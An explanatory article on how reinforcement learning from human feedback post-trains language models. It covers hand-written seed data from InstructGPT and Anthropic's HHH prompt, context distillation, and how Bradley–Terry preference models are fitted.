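# What reinforcement learning from human feedback adds to a pretrained language model, and why it starts from hand-written data

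## What does pretraining leave open, and where does human feedback come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages and books. Usually, people first write some example answers by hand, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare answers the model generates, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score higher.

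### From predicting text to answering a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers feed it real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (parameters) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

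Pretraining doesn't set a person's request apart from other text, so a base model continues the request as it would the opening of any document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) compares the base model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained with human feedback, on the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT's answer begins "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", then says they sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see.

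GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction. On a web page, a line like that could easily be in a list of exercises, where the next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 guesses a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". The article is slightly wrong to say that GPT-3 explains gravity and relativity to the child, because the completion that OpenAI printed only adds requests. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reports Leike describing the same behavior, with climate change as the next topic.

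One completion that a company picked for an announcement can't show how often this happens, and base models do often produce the right answer. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook whose print edition appeared in July 2026, gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then carried on with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray search query and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by further training of Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The base model had the fact, but pretraining had not settled that the text should be an answer or where the answer should end.

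Pretraining also leaves open which answer to give. A reply to the moon-landing prompt can be one sentence or six, can mention Apollo 11 or omit it, and can be charming but false. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, attributes this problem to a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

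### The stages in order

Post-training is the term for everything after pretraining. The sequence OpenAI used for InstructGPT became the standard one, and it starts with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers that people wrote for the model to imitate. For the moon-landing prompt, one of the roughly 40 contractors OpenAI hired as labellers would write a few sentences that a six-year-old could follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model further on the demonstrations. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data now consists only of requests followed by good answers. After enough of them, an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. Demonstrations are part of the seed dataset, which people write by hand to start the process before the system's own outputs are useful. OpenAI's labellers even had to write the first prompts, because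 customers seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3.

Imitation alone has practical limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

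A comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) prints several later models' answers to the moon-landing prompt, and two of them make a realistic pair. One is a list of four bullet points that names Apollo 11 and ends with a question about whether the summary helps. The other is a five-sentence paragraph about planting a flag and bringing back moon rocks, and it ends with how the landing still inspires curiosity. A labeller who takes "a few sentences" literally will reject the list. Another may think a child would lose patience with the paragraph. Both labellers can state a preference without writing an answer themselves.

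In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried early on to have people score texts numerically rather than compare them, but found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

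Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers train a preference model, which many papers call a reward model, to score answers in people's place. They usually start with a language model and replace its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number as the score. They then train it on people's comparisons of answers, so that it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. The trained model can score answers that nobody has judged, but those scores can be wrong.

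The last stage trains the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole answer, and the policy is the language model being trained, which normally starts as a copy of the SFT model. The policy answers a prompt, the preference model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. People don't write or judge answers during this loop, but developers can ask labellers to compare answers from the improved policy, then retrain the preference model with the new comparisons.

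The objective also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference model. The reference is the starting model, usually the SFT model. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Ziegler and colleagues give two relevant reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the preference model's scores are valid. They also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic in their writing-style experiments, where labellers judged only style. For example, if labellers slightly favoured moon-landing answers with a friendly last line, a policy trained without the penalty could drift towards answers that contain only friendly remarks and nothing about the moon landing.

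### From Atari to chatbots

Before researchers applied the method to language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People chose between video clips one to two seconds long. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip. The researchers wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise as well done but can't necessarily demonstrate. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. With 5,000 comparisons, they changed the style of its text so that people preferred the result to the original model's 86% of the time. With 60,000 comparisons on summarisation, they got models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source.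 Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in 2020. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent, and labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had trained the model with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected data.

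By 2026 the preference model is one source of reward among several. Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from checking, for example, whether a maths answer is correct or a piece of code passes a test. The RLHF Book describes the recipe for Tülu 3 as about a million instruction examples, mostly machine-written, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used verifiable rewards, with preference models added at the end for general requests. The companies behind the leading closed models have not published full recipes, so these open ones have to stand in for them. Liu and colleagues see verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because a checker captures only a narrow notion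 of quality. For example, a program can count the sentences in an answer to the moon-landing prompt, but it has no simple way to check whether a six-year-old would understand them.

### Three claims about what feedback does

InstructGPT answers requests in general, not just one prompt about the moon, and many of them are requests that no labeller ever saw. "Structure" here means regularities like this in a model's behaviour, including in cases that its training examples do not settle. A memorised reply to a single prompt would not count. It is hard to tell which training stage a given piece of structure comes from, and people who discuss RLHF tend to conflate three different answers. The contrast between GPT-3 and InstructGPT is consistent with all three, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

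On one account, feedback adds information. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues show this most clearly, because the agents that learned from people never received the game's score or the robot task's reward. Whatever they learned about the goal came from the comparisons. The case is less clear for language models, since pretraining text is full of people's opinions about good and bad writing. Still, a developer can't learn from that text whether these labellers, for this product, want a list or a paragraph. According to the InstructGPT paper, the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers, and its developers do not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

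A different view is that feedback selects among behaviours the base model already has. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that the process "unlocks" capabilities that were hard to reach by prompting. It argued that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had little capacity to teach anything new. That is indirect evidence at best, since brief training can still teach something. Post-training's share has also grown since then, to about 5% of the compute for DeepSeek R1 by Lambert's estimate, and he expects it to keep growing. He now thinks the selection view, which he calls elicitation, is likely to hold only for lighter post-training recipes.

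Prompting gives a more direct test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt was preceded by a few worked examples. Prompting therefore closed some of the gap without any further training, so some of the behaviour was already in GPT-3 and only had to be selected. The rest could be behaviour that prompting doesn't elicit well, or it could be new. Selecting behaviour can also add information, because picking one of the many continuations a base model could produce requires information about which one people want.

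The remaining claim is about generalisation, meaning how a model handles prompts unlike its training data. OpenAI's fine-tuning data was over 96% English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise code and answer questions about it. Its developers took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of "following instructions". But their probes were informal, and InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, so the result can't be attributed to either one. In the RLHF Book, Lambert claims more specifically that RLHF generalises far better across domains than SFT does. His intuition is that SFT pushes the model towards one particular answer, token by token, while RLHF works on whole answers and also supplies examples of what to avoid. Testing this requires comparing two models from the same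 base, one trained with SFT alone and one with reinforcement learning added, on prompts far from anything either was trained on.

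## What is in the hand-written seed data, and why does the process start there?

People can compare a language model's answers only if someone sends it requests and it answers them. A base model often fails to answer, so its users learn to stop sending plain requests. Hand-written seed data helps the process get past both problems. Two projects, OpenAI's InstructGPT and an early assistant from Anthropic, which later released the Claude models, described their seed data in enough detail to trace it from the writers to the preference model.

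### Four kinds of seed

People start the process by writing prompts, answers, comparisons or principles, and a project may need some of these and not others.

A demonstration consists of a prompt and an answer, which different people can write. OpenAI's labellers, for example, answered both their own prompts and prompts that customers had sent. The prompts determine which requests the model practises on, so if none asks for a poem, no labeller writes or judges one. The answer shows what a good response to its prompt looks like, including its length and tone.

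Labellers make most RLHF comparisons later, on answers that a model generated, so these are not seed data. Researchers make a few comparisons at the start, mainly to get labellers whose choices match their own. Ziegler and colleagues gave the labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. OpenAI's researchers ranked some model answers themselves and hired labellers partly on how closely the labellers' rankings matched theirs, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

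Principles are written statements of what makes an answer good. OpenAI's instructions to labellers point out that "the president" does not necessarily mean the US president. For borderline cases, they suggest asking which answer you would rather get from a customer assistant. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same pair of answers could get opposite labels. In these projects people read most of the principles, though developers can also give them to a model, as in later work with written constitutions.

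### InstructGPT: writing requests before customers send them

OpenAI already had customers sending prompts to GPT-3 through its API, the service that connects customers' software to the model. But these customers had adapted to a base model by writing the beginning of a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. In OpenAI's illustrative examples, a GPT-3 customer who wants a passage simplified for a child writes that a second grader has asked what it means, pastes in the passage, and ends with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". A customer of the later InstructGPT models writes "Summarize this for a second-grade student" and pastes in the text. Prompts of the GPT-3 kind would give a model little practice at following instructions.

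So OpenAI asked labellers to write prompts themselves. For "plain" prompts, labellers made up any task they liked, as long as the collection stayed varied. They based "user-based" prompts on the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeller first turned them into vague task descriptions without identifying details.

The remaining kind was "few-shot", meaning a prompt that contains a few worked examples. A labeller wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several query-response pairs, such as tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". OpenAI could turn K pairs into K training examples, each with K−1 pairs in the prompt as worked examples and the remaining query left for the model to answer. One instruction and five marked tweets therefore produced five training examples.

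OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material, using only supervised fine-tuning, and released it to customers as a beta in early 2021. Customers could then send it instructions, which OpenAI began to collect from the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI notified users there that it might train on what they typed. It dropped near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts per customer, and filtered out personal information.

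The prompts behind the published InstructGPT models come from both sources, in proportions that change sharply from stage to stage:

| Training set | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Labellers' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations, for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Comparisons, for the preference model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

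The labellers' 11,295 examples were less varied than that number suggests, because OpenAI built many of them from the same instruction by swapping the worked examples around. The median labeller prompt was 324 tokens long and had an 18-token answer, while the median customer prompt in the same set had 67 tokens and a 39-token answer. The labellers' lengths fit prompts that show several marked tweets followed by one more to mark. The number of separate instructions labellers wrote must be well below 11,295, but we can't tell from the counts how far below.

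The last row shows zero because labellers wrote none of its 31,144 prompts, but customers wrote those prompts as instructions because an earlier model, trained on labellers' prompts, had made it worthwhile to do so. Since customers write prompts to suit the model they are using, OpenAI thought prompts written for InstructGPT would probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. It repeated its evaluation on prompts written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly.

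OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on existing data, and the resulting models did worse on customers' prompts than the SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations that people had written for the purpose. The existing data came from FLAN and T0, two compilations of public research datasets that cover tasks such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each task. OpenAI trained a separate model on about a million examples from each compilation. The FLAN model beat the SFT model only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model beat it 26.8% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the SFT model, because the same team of labellers wrote its demonstrations and judged the results. OpenAI attributes the gap to the research datasets' emphasis on tasks with answers that are easy to check. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what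 customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Anthropic: fourteen invented conversations

Anthropic's researchers got a usable assistant from far less writing. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out to make a model that was helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Two of them, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote 14 conversations between a person and an imaginary AI assistant, about 4,600 words in all. They wrote them ad hoc, before the team had built any evaluations, and did not tune them afterwards. By comparison, OpenAI's demonstration answers alone come to roughly 600,000 tokens, based on their number and average length, though this counts any reused answers more than once.

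The full text is on GitHub, where the account jareddk posted it as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens with a short statement of principles, according to which the AI tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations that follow, one person asks whether salting the water for spaghetti matters, another asks for a Python function, and a third asks for an essay on the space programme and then for a rewrite with more about industry. When someone asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant recommends looking it up because its memory is hazy. When pressed, it gives what it remembers and asks the person to check. This seed contains prompts, answers and principles, but no comparisons.

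The researchers used it by placing the whole text in front of each new user's message. The model then has to continue a series of conversations in which a capable assistant answers whatever people ask, so the most likely continuation is another answer of the same sort. None of the model's parameters change. The knowledge of Python or physics that the assistant needs for other questions must come from pretraining, since the conversations can't supply it and only select how the model uses it.

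The conversations also affected behaviour that none of them demonstrates. The assistant never refuses to help with something dangerous in them, yet models with the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did better on a test of harmlessness. This counts as structure, since the examples don't settle those cases. The evidence is fairly thin, however, because the test had only about fifty hand-written comparisons for each quality, and Olsson and Kaplan, who wrote the conversations, also helped write the tests. The assistant also comes quite close to refusing in one conversation, where a person demands to know whether women should be housewives and it repeatedly declines to give a verdict.

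### Context distillation

Putting 4,600 words in front of every message is wasteful because they take computing time and memory to process and fill part of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. Fine-tuning the model on the conversations would avoid this, but it would train the model to predict text like the conversations, when the researchers wanted it to behave as though it had just read them. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. If it is instead fine-tuned on that sequence and then given a blank page, it won't predict 64, because the sequence it learned begins with 1.

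Their solution was context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to make the predictions that the original model makes with it. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

Here C is the fixed text of the prompt and X is a piece of ordinary text. p₀ is the original model, which is given C followed by X. p_θ is the model in training, with parameters θ, which is given only X. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in the KL penalty. It is zero when the two models' predictions are identical, so a perfectly distilled model would act as if the 14 conversations always came before the user's message.

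The researchers took text samples, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They put the HHH prompt in front of each sample and had their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predict every next token. At each position, they stored the 50 most probable tokens with their probabilities and grouped all other tokens into one extra category. Then they trained models of every size to reproduce these predictions without seeing the prompt. The hand-written prompt therefore shaped the training targets without anyone having to write more answers.

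Distillation lost a little quality, as contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. The researchers also tried a prompt with a single conversation. With this shorter prompt, the largest model won 47% of its matches against the full prompt, and the next largest won 44%, so one example seems to preserve most of what contractors could notice. The researchers did not include a model without any prompt in the comparison because it would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of its turn.

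### From the seed to the preference model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) began collecting human feedback with the distilled model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that it was the only model available at the start of the project to their crowdworkers, people hired online to chat with it. A worker typed a message, the model produced two replies, and the worker chose one and continued the conversation from it. In the helpfulness task, workers chose the better reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. This produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

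A preference model trained on these then helped to collect another 54,000 comparisons. The distilled model generated several replies, usually 16, and workers compared ones that the preference model had scored highly. Only the last 22,000 comparisons came from models that had been through reinforcement learning. So about 140,000 of the 162,000 comparisons, or 86%, are judgements about text from a model shaped by the 14 conversations (leaving aside a very small number of replies from smaller models).

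*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most of InstructGPT's comparisons also came from supervised policies, which were trained on hand-written demonstrations. Some came from policies already improved by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. These rankings added new information only about the answers the labellers saw.

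This matters because a preference model learns the distinctions that its comparisons contain. Suppose every demonstration for a prompt like the one about the moon landing is a short paragraph, and the SFT model learns to write short paragraphs. Labellers will then teach the preference model which paragraphs are clearer or more accurate, but they will never choose between a paragraph and a list. If the policy later starts to write lists, the preference model will still score them, even though labellers never compared any lists for prompts like this one.

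The seed data also affects the final model in other ways. OpenAI built InstructGPT's preference model from an SFT model, so it started with parameters that the demonstrations had changed. Anthropic used the distilled model instead of the usual SFT model as the reference for the KL penalty, although Bai and colleagues set the penalty so low that they suspected it was unnecessary.

### Does the process need a hand-written seed?

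The argument that the process has to start with hand-written data is short. A preference model needs comparisons between answers, and those answers should come from a model similar to the one in training, so that the scores apply to it. A base model doesn't give usable answers, so people have to write some first. Each step is reasonable for a general assistant in 2021, but not every step is true in general, and the conclusion doesn't follow from these steps alone.

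Comparisons are necessary, but the ones used at the start don't have to be collected specially for the task. Askell and colleagues took 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange and treated the one with more votes as better, with a bonus if the person asking had accepted it. They took 1.1 million pairs from Reddit comments in a similar way. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia, where they treated a page as better after an editor had removed vandalism. Preference models trained first on these pairs were considerably more accurate after only 500 or 5,000 further comparisons on the final task. Those further comparisons were still needed because votes on Stack Exchange reflect what its users like, which is not the same as what a particular developer wants from an assistant.

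How similar the compared answers must be to the policy's own depends on how far training moves the policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by having people compare answers from the original model alone, or also from the policy as it improved. Judges split almost evenly between the two resulting policies on writing style, but for summaries of Reddit posts they preferred the policy trained with the newer comparisons 71% of the time. This is a good reason to keep collecting comparisons, but it doesn't show that people must write the first answers.

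The claim about base models varies most with the task. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book excerpts in a more positive or more descriptive way. Base models already continue text, so the researchers needed no demonstrations. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, an existing collection of books, then sampled continuations from the model and sent them straight to labellers. The prompts were excerpts from the same books, and the researchers wrote only the instructions and example comparisons for Scale AI.

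A base model's output is a much worse starting point for an assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that one output in ten properly answers the request. If labellers compare random pairs, 81% of the pairs will contain no answer, 18% will contain one, and 1% will contain two. Only comparisons within that 1% can show which of two answers is better. The pairs with one answer might be enough to train a policy that answers more often, which would make new comparisons more useful. So a seed may not be strictly necessary even here, but it saves labellers from spending most of their time choosing between two useless texts.

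If suitable example answers already exist, people don't need to write new ones for training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used Reddit posts that users had summarized themselves under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). From about 3 million posts, they selected 123,169, keeping only forums that most people could understand and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these, then used the fine-tuned models to generate the first summaries for comparison and as the starting point for both the policy and the preference model. This process included every part of the InstructGPT sequence except the purpose-written demonstrations. People preferred summaries from the smaller of the two final policies to the posters' own 61% of the time, so the original summaries didn't have to be excellent either.

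Bai and colleagues go further and say that the only essential steps are collecting human feedback, fitting a preference model and reinforcement learning. They contrast their work with InstructGPT because they had no supervised stage and regarded context distillation as closer to prompting. That is a fair description of their training, and it shows that an assistant can do without thousands of demonstrations. But every one of their RLHF models began as a context-distilled model that drew on 14 hand-written demonstrations, so their work doesn't show that an assistant can do without a hand-written seed.

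What a project needs therefore depends on how far its task is from something the base model already does, and on whether people have already written suitable examples for other reasons. Continuing a story in a certain style required no example answers. Summarising Reddit posts required many, but Reddit users had supplied them. For a general assistant, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relied on found text alone, and both had people write examples of how it should respond. (Some later reasoning models began reinforcement learning with no demonstrations at all, but on problems where a program could check the answer.)

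The two companies' seeds also differ because they obtained prompts differently. OpenAI wanted to train its model on the kinds of requests customers would make, but customers wouldn't make them until a model could follow instructions, so labellers had to invent the first ones. Anthropic paid people to chat with a model and used their messages as prompts, so at the outset it needed only a model that could hold a conversation. For reinforcement learning, it took 137,000 prompts from those conversations and had a language model generate another 369,000, by showing it about ten good human messages and letting it continue.

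## How is a preference model fitted, and what do carefully written examples do for it?

A labeller who compares two answers records only which one is better, but a preference model outputs a score for each answer, so developers need a rule that links scores to choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons.

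### Turning choices into scores

The preference model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

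Fitting the model means finding parameters that make the labellers' actual choices probable. If y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the model scores a paragraph about the moon landing 1 point above a bulleted list, which gives the paragraph a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picks the paragraph, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picks the list.

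Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and a surprising label has more effect than an expected one. Each label pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option the labeller rejected. Here that probability is 0.27 when the labeller agrees with the model and 0.73 when they disagree. If 73 of 100 labellers pick the paragraph, their 73 small pushes balance the 27 large ones in the other direction, and the gap settles at about 1. If all 100 pick it, every push widens the gap, which keeps growing as long as training continues.

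Because every answer gets a single score, the model also predicts the outcome of comparisons that nobody made. If the paragraph is 1 point above the list and the list is 1 point above a vague one-line reply, labellers should prefer the paragraph to the one-line reply 88% of the time. But a single score can't represent disagreement among labellers. If half of them love lists and the other half hate them, the paragraph and the list get equal scores, as they would if nobody cared about the difference.

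Comparisons also can't determine the absolute level of the scores, only the differences between them, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey for statisticians. Adding 10 to every score leaves every probability and every loss unchanged. The added number can vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. So a score of 3 for an answer about the moon and 2 for a recipe doesn't mean that the answer about the moon is better. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fixed the level by shifting all the scores so that the labellers' hand-written demonstrations averaged 0.

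### From rankings to pairs

OpenAI had InstructGPT's labellers rank several answers at a time because this was faster than judging pairs one by one. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but these are far from 36 independent judgements, because some pairs follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C, so comparing A with C adds no information. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, and about 18 or 19 yes-or-no judgements would be enough to identify one order.

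At first OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the preference model then overfitted in a single pass over the data, getting better on the training pairs but worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight times. OpenAI then grouped all the pairs from each prompt into a single training example. The model scores each answer once and the loss averages over the pairs, so a ranking of nine answers doesn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. This saved computing time, stopped the overfitting and made the model more accurate on new comparisons.

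### What the starting model contributes

A new final layer turns a language model into a preference model. The rest of the network condenses the prompt and answer into a list of numbers called features, which this layer takes as input. Meta's LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features and GPT-3 has 12,288. In the simplest version, the new layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting those weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers being compared.

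In practice developers train the whole network, but the simple version makes it easier to see what each stage contributes. Pretraining supplies most of the features, and the comparisons determine how much each one raises or lowers the score. Labellers' choices can teach the model to favour plain words for a six-year-old, but it learns this much more easily if it already has some representation of how plain a text is.

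In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of reasoning models from NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) fitted several models to the company's preference data to test how much the starting model matters. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, meaning how often a preference model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy rose from 92.0% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to 95.2% with the 72-billion-parameter version. The smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style and less on its overall quality. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, built for reasoning, scored 46% in its thinking mode, worse than guessing, but 92% with that mode switched off. A 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 15 million other preference pairs learned faster at first but finished slightly behind plain Qwen2.5, at 94.1%.

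OpenAI used a preference model with 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because it required less compute and because training a 175-billion-parameter preference model could be unstable.

### How accurate preference models get, and how often people agree

A preference model's accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Bai and colleagues measured it for seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that it grew roughly log-linearly with both the number of comparisons and model size. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 helped about as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. This is only a rule of thumb, because the trend was less regular when they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, and some summarisation data didn't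 follow it.

They also checked whether the predicted probabilities were right. For models trained only on helpfulness data, the predictions were very close to the actual rates, so an answer with a 1-point lead did win about 73% of the time. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident. This accuracy matters for reinforcement learning because the gap between two scores then predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring answer, at least for answers like the ones in the training data.

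Labellers often disagree with each other, which limits how accurate a preference model can be. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four people judged each pair of answers. One person's choice matched the others' 67.0% of the time on average, ranging from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. These rates can't be compared fairly across projects, because agreement depends heavily on how similar the answers are.

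Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a preference model can be, but the size of the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers agree 72.6% of the time because they are unanimous about some pairs and split evenly on the rest, even a perfect model would predict a labeller's choice only 72.6% of the time. If every pair instead splits them about 84 to 16, the agreement rate is the same, but a perfect model could be right 84% of the time. OpenAI's preference models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose judgements they had trained on, so they may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

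OpenAI also tested whether the preference model had learned the tastes of particular people. It split its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%, so most of what the model had learned also applied to labellers outside its training data, though all the labellers had worked from the same instructions. A fitted model can also be more consistent than individual labellers. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because training averages out some of the crowdworkers' individual mistakes.

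### Prompts and contrasting answers

More comparisons help, but people can also make each one more informative through the prompt, the choice of answers to compare, and the instructions they give labellers.

A prompt determines which differences between answers can matter. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter "g". If the prompt asked only for a goldfish poem, labellers would choose between answers on charm or rhythm, and the preference model would learn nothing about obeying a rule. When the prompt includes the rule, a labeller or a program can judge whether each answer obeys it.

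The same example shows how to build a contrasting pair. A developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the rule and once without, then attaches both poems to the prompt that includes the rule and marks the one that follows it as preferred. Ideally, the poems differ only in whether they follow the rule, so the preference model learns to reward exactly that. In practice it is hard to change just one thing. Lambert notes that his poem without the rule was also worse, so a model fitted to this pair could learn to reward either following the rule or writing better verse.

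If two features always change together, the logistic regression can't be used to determine which of them people care about. Including pairs in which the features vary separately solves this problem. For example, if labellers usually prefer longer answers because these contain more facts, the data must also include some long answers that lose to short ones.

Wang and colleagues created such pairs deliberately. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off topic. A newer and stronger version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the rewritten prompt, while DeepSeek-V3 answered the original. They labelled the weaker model's answer as better. With the moon-landing prompt, the rejected answer might be an excellent explanation of why the moon changes shape. A preference model that only rewards good writing will get this pair wrong, so it has to learn to check whether the answer fits the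 request. The pairs would have been too easy if the rejected answers hadn't come from the stronger model. The researchers also tried asking strong models to write answers with subtle errors, but that didn't work.

These pairs were part of a mixture of 82,000. Another 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its successor, HelpSteer3, has 40,000 pairs that cover general requests, science, code and several languages. Annotators scored each pair from −3 to 3 by which answer was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs scored 0, where the answers were about equally good, and kept 36,000. Their ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) varied the starting model but not the data mixture, so it isn't clear how much the off-topic pairs contributed. Lambert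 describes the HelpSteer sets as the largest recent human preference data released for language models, which suggests that little of this data is public.

### What the labelling instructions change

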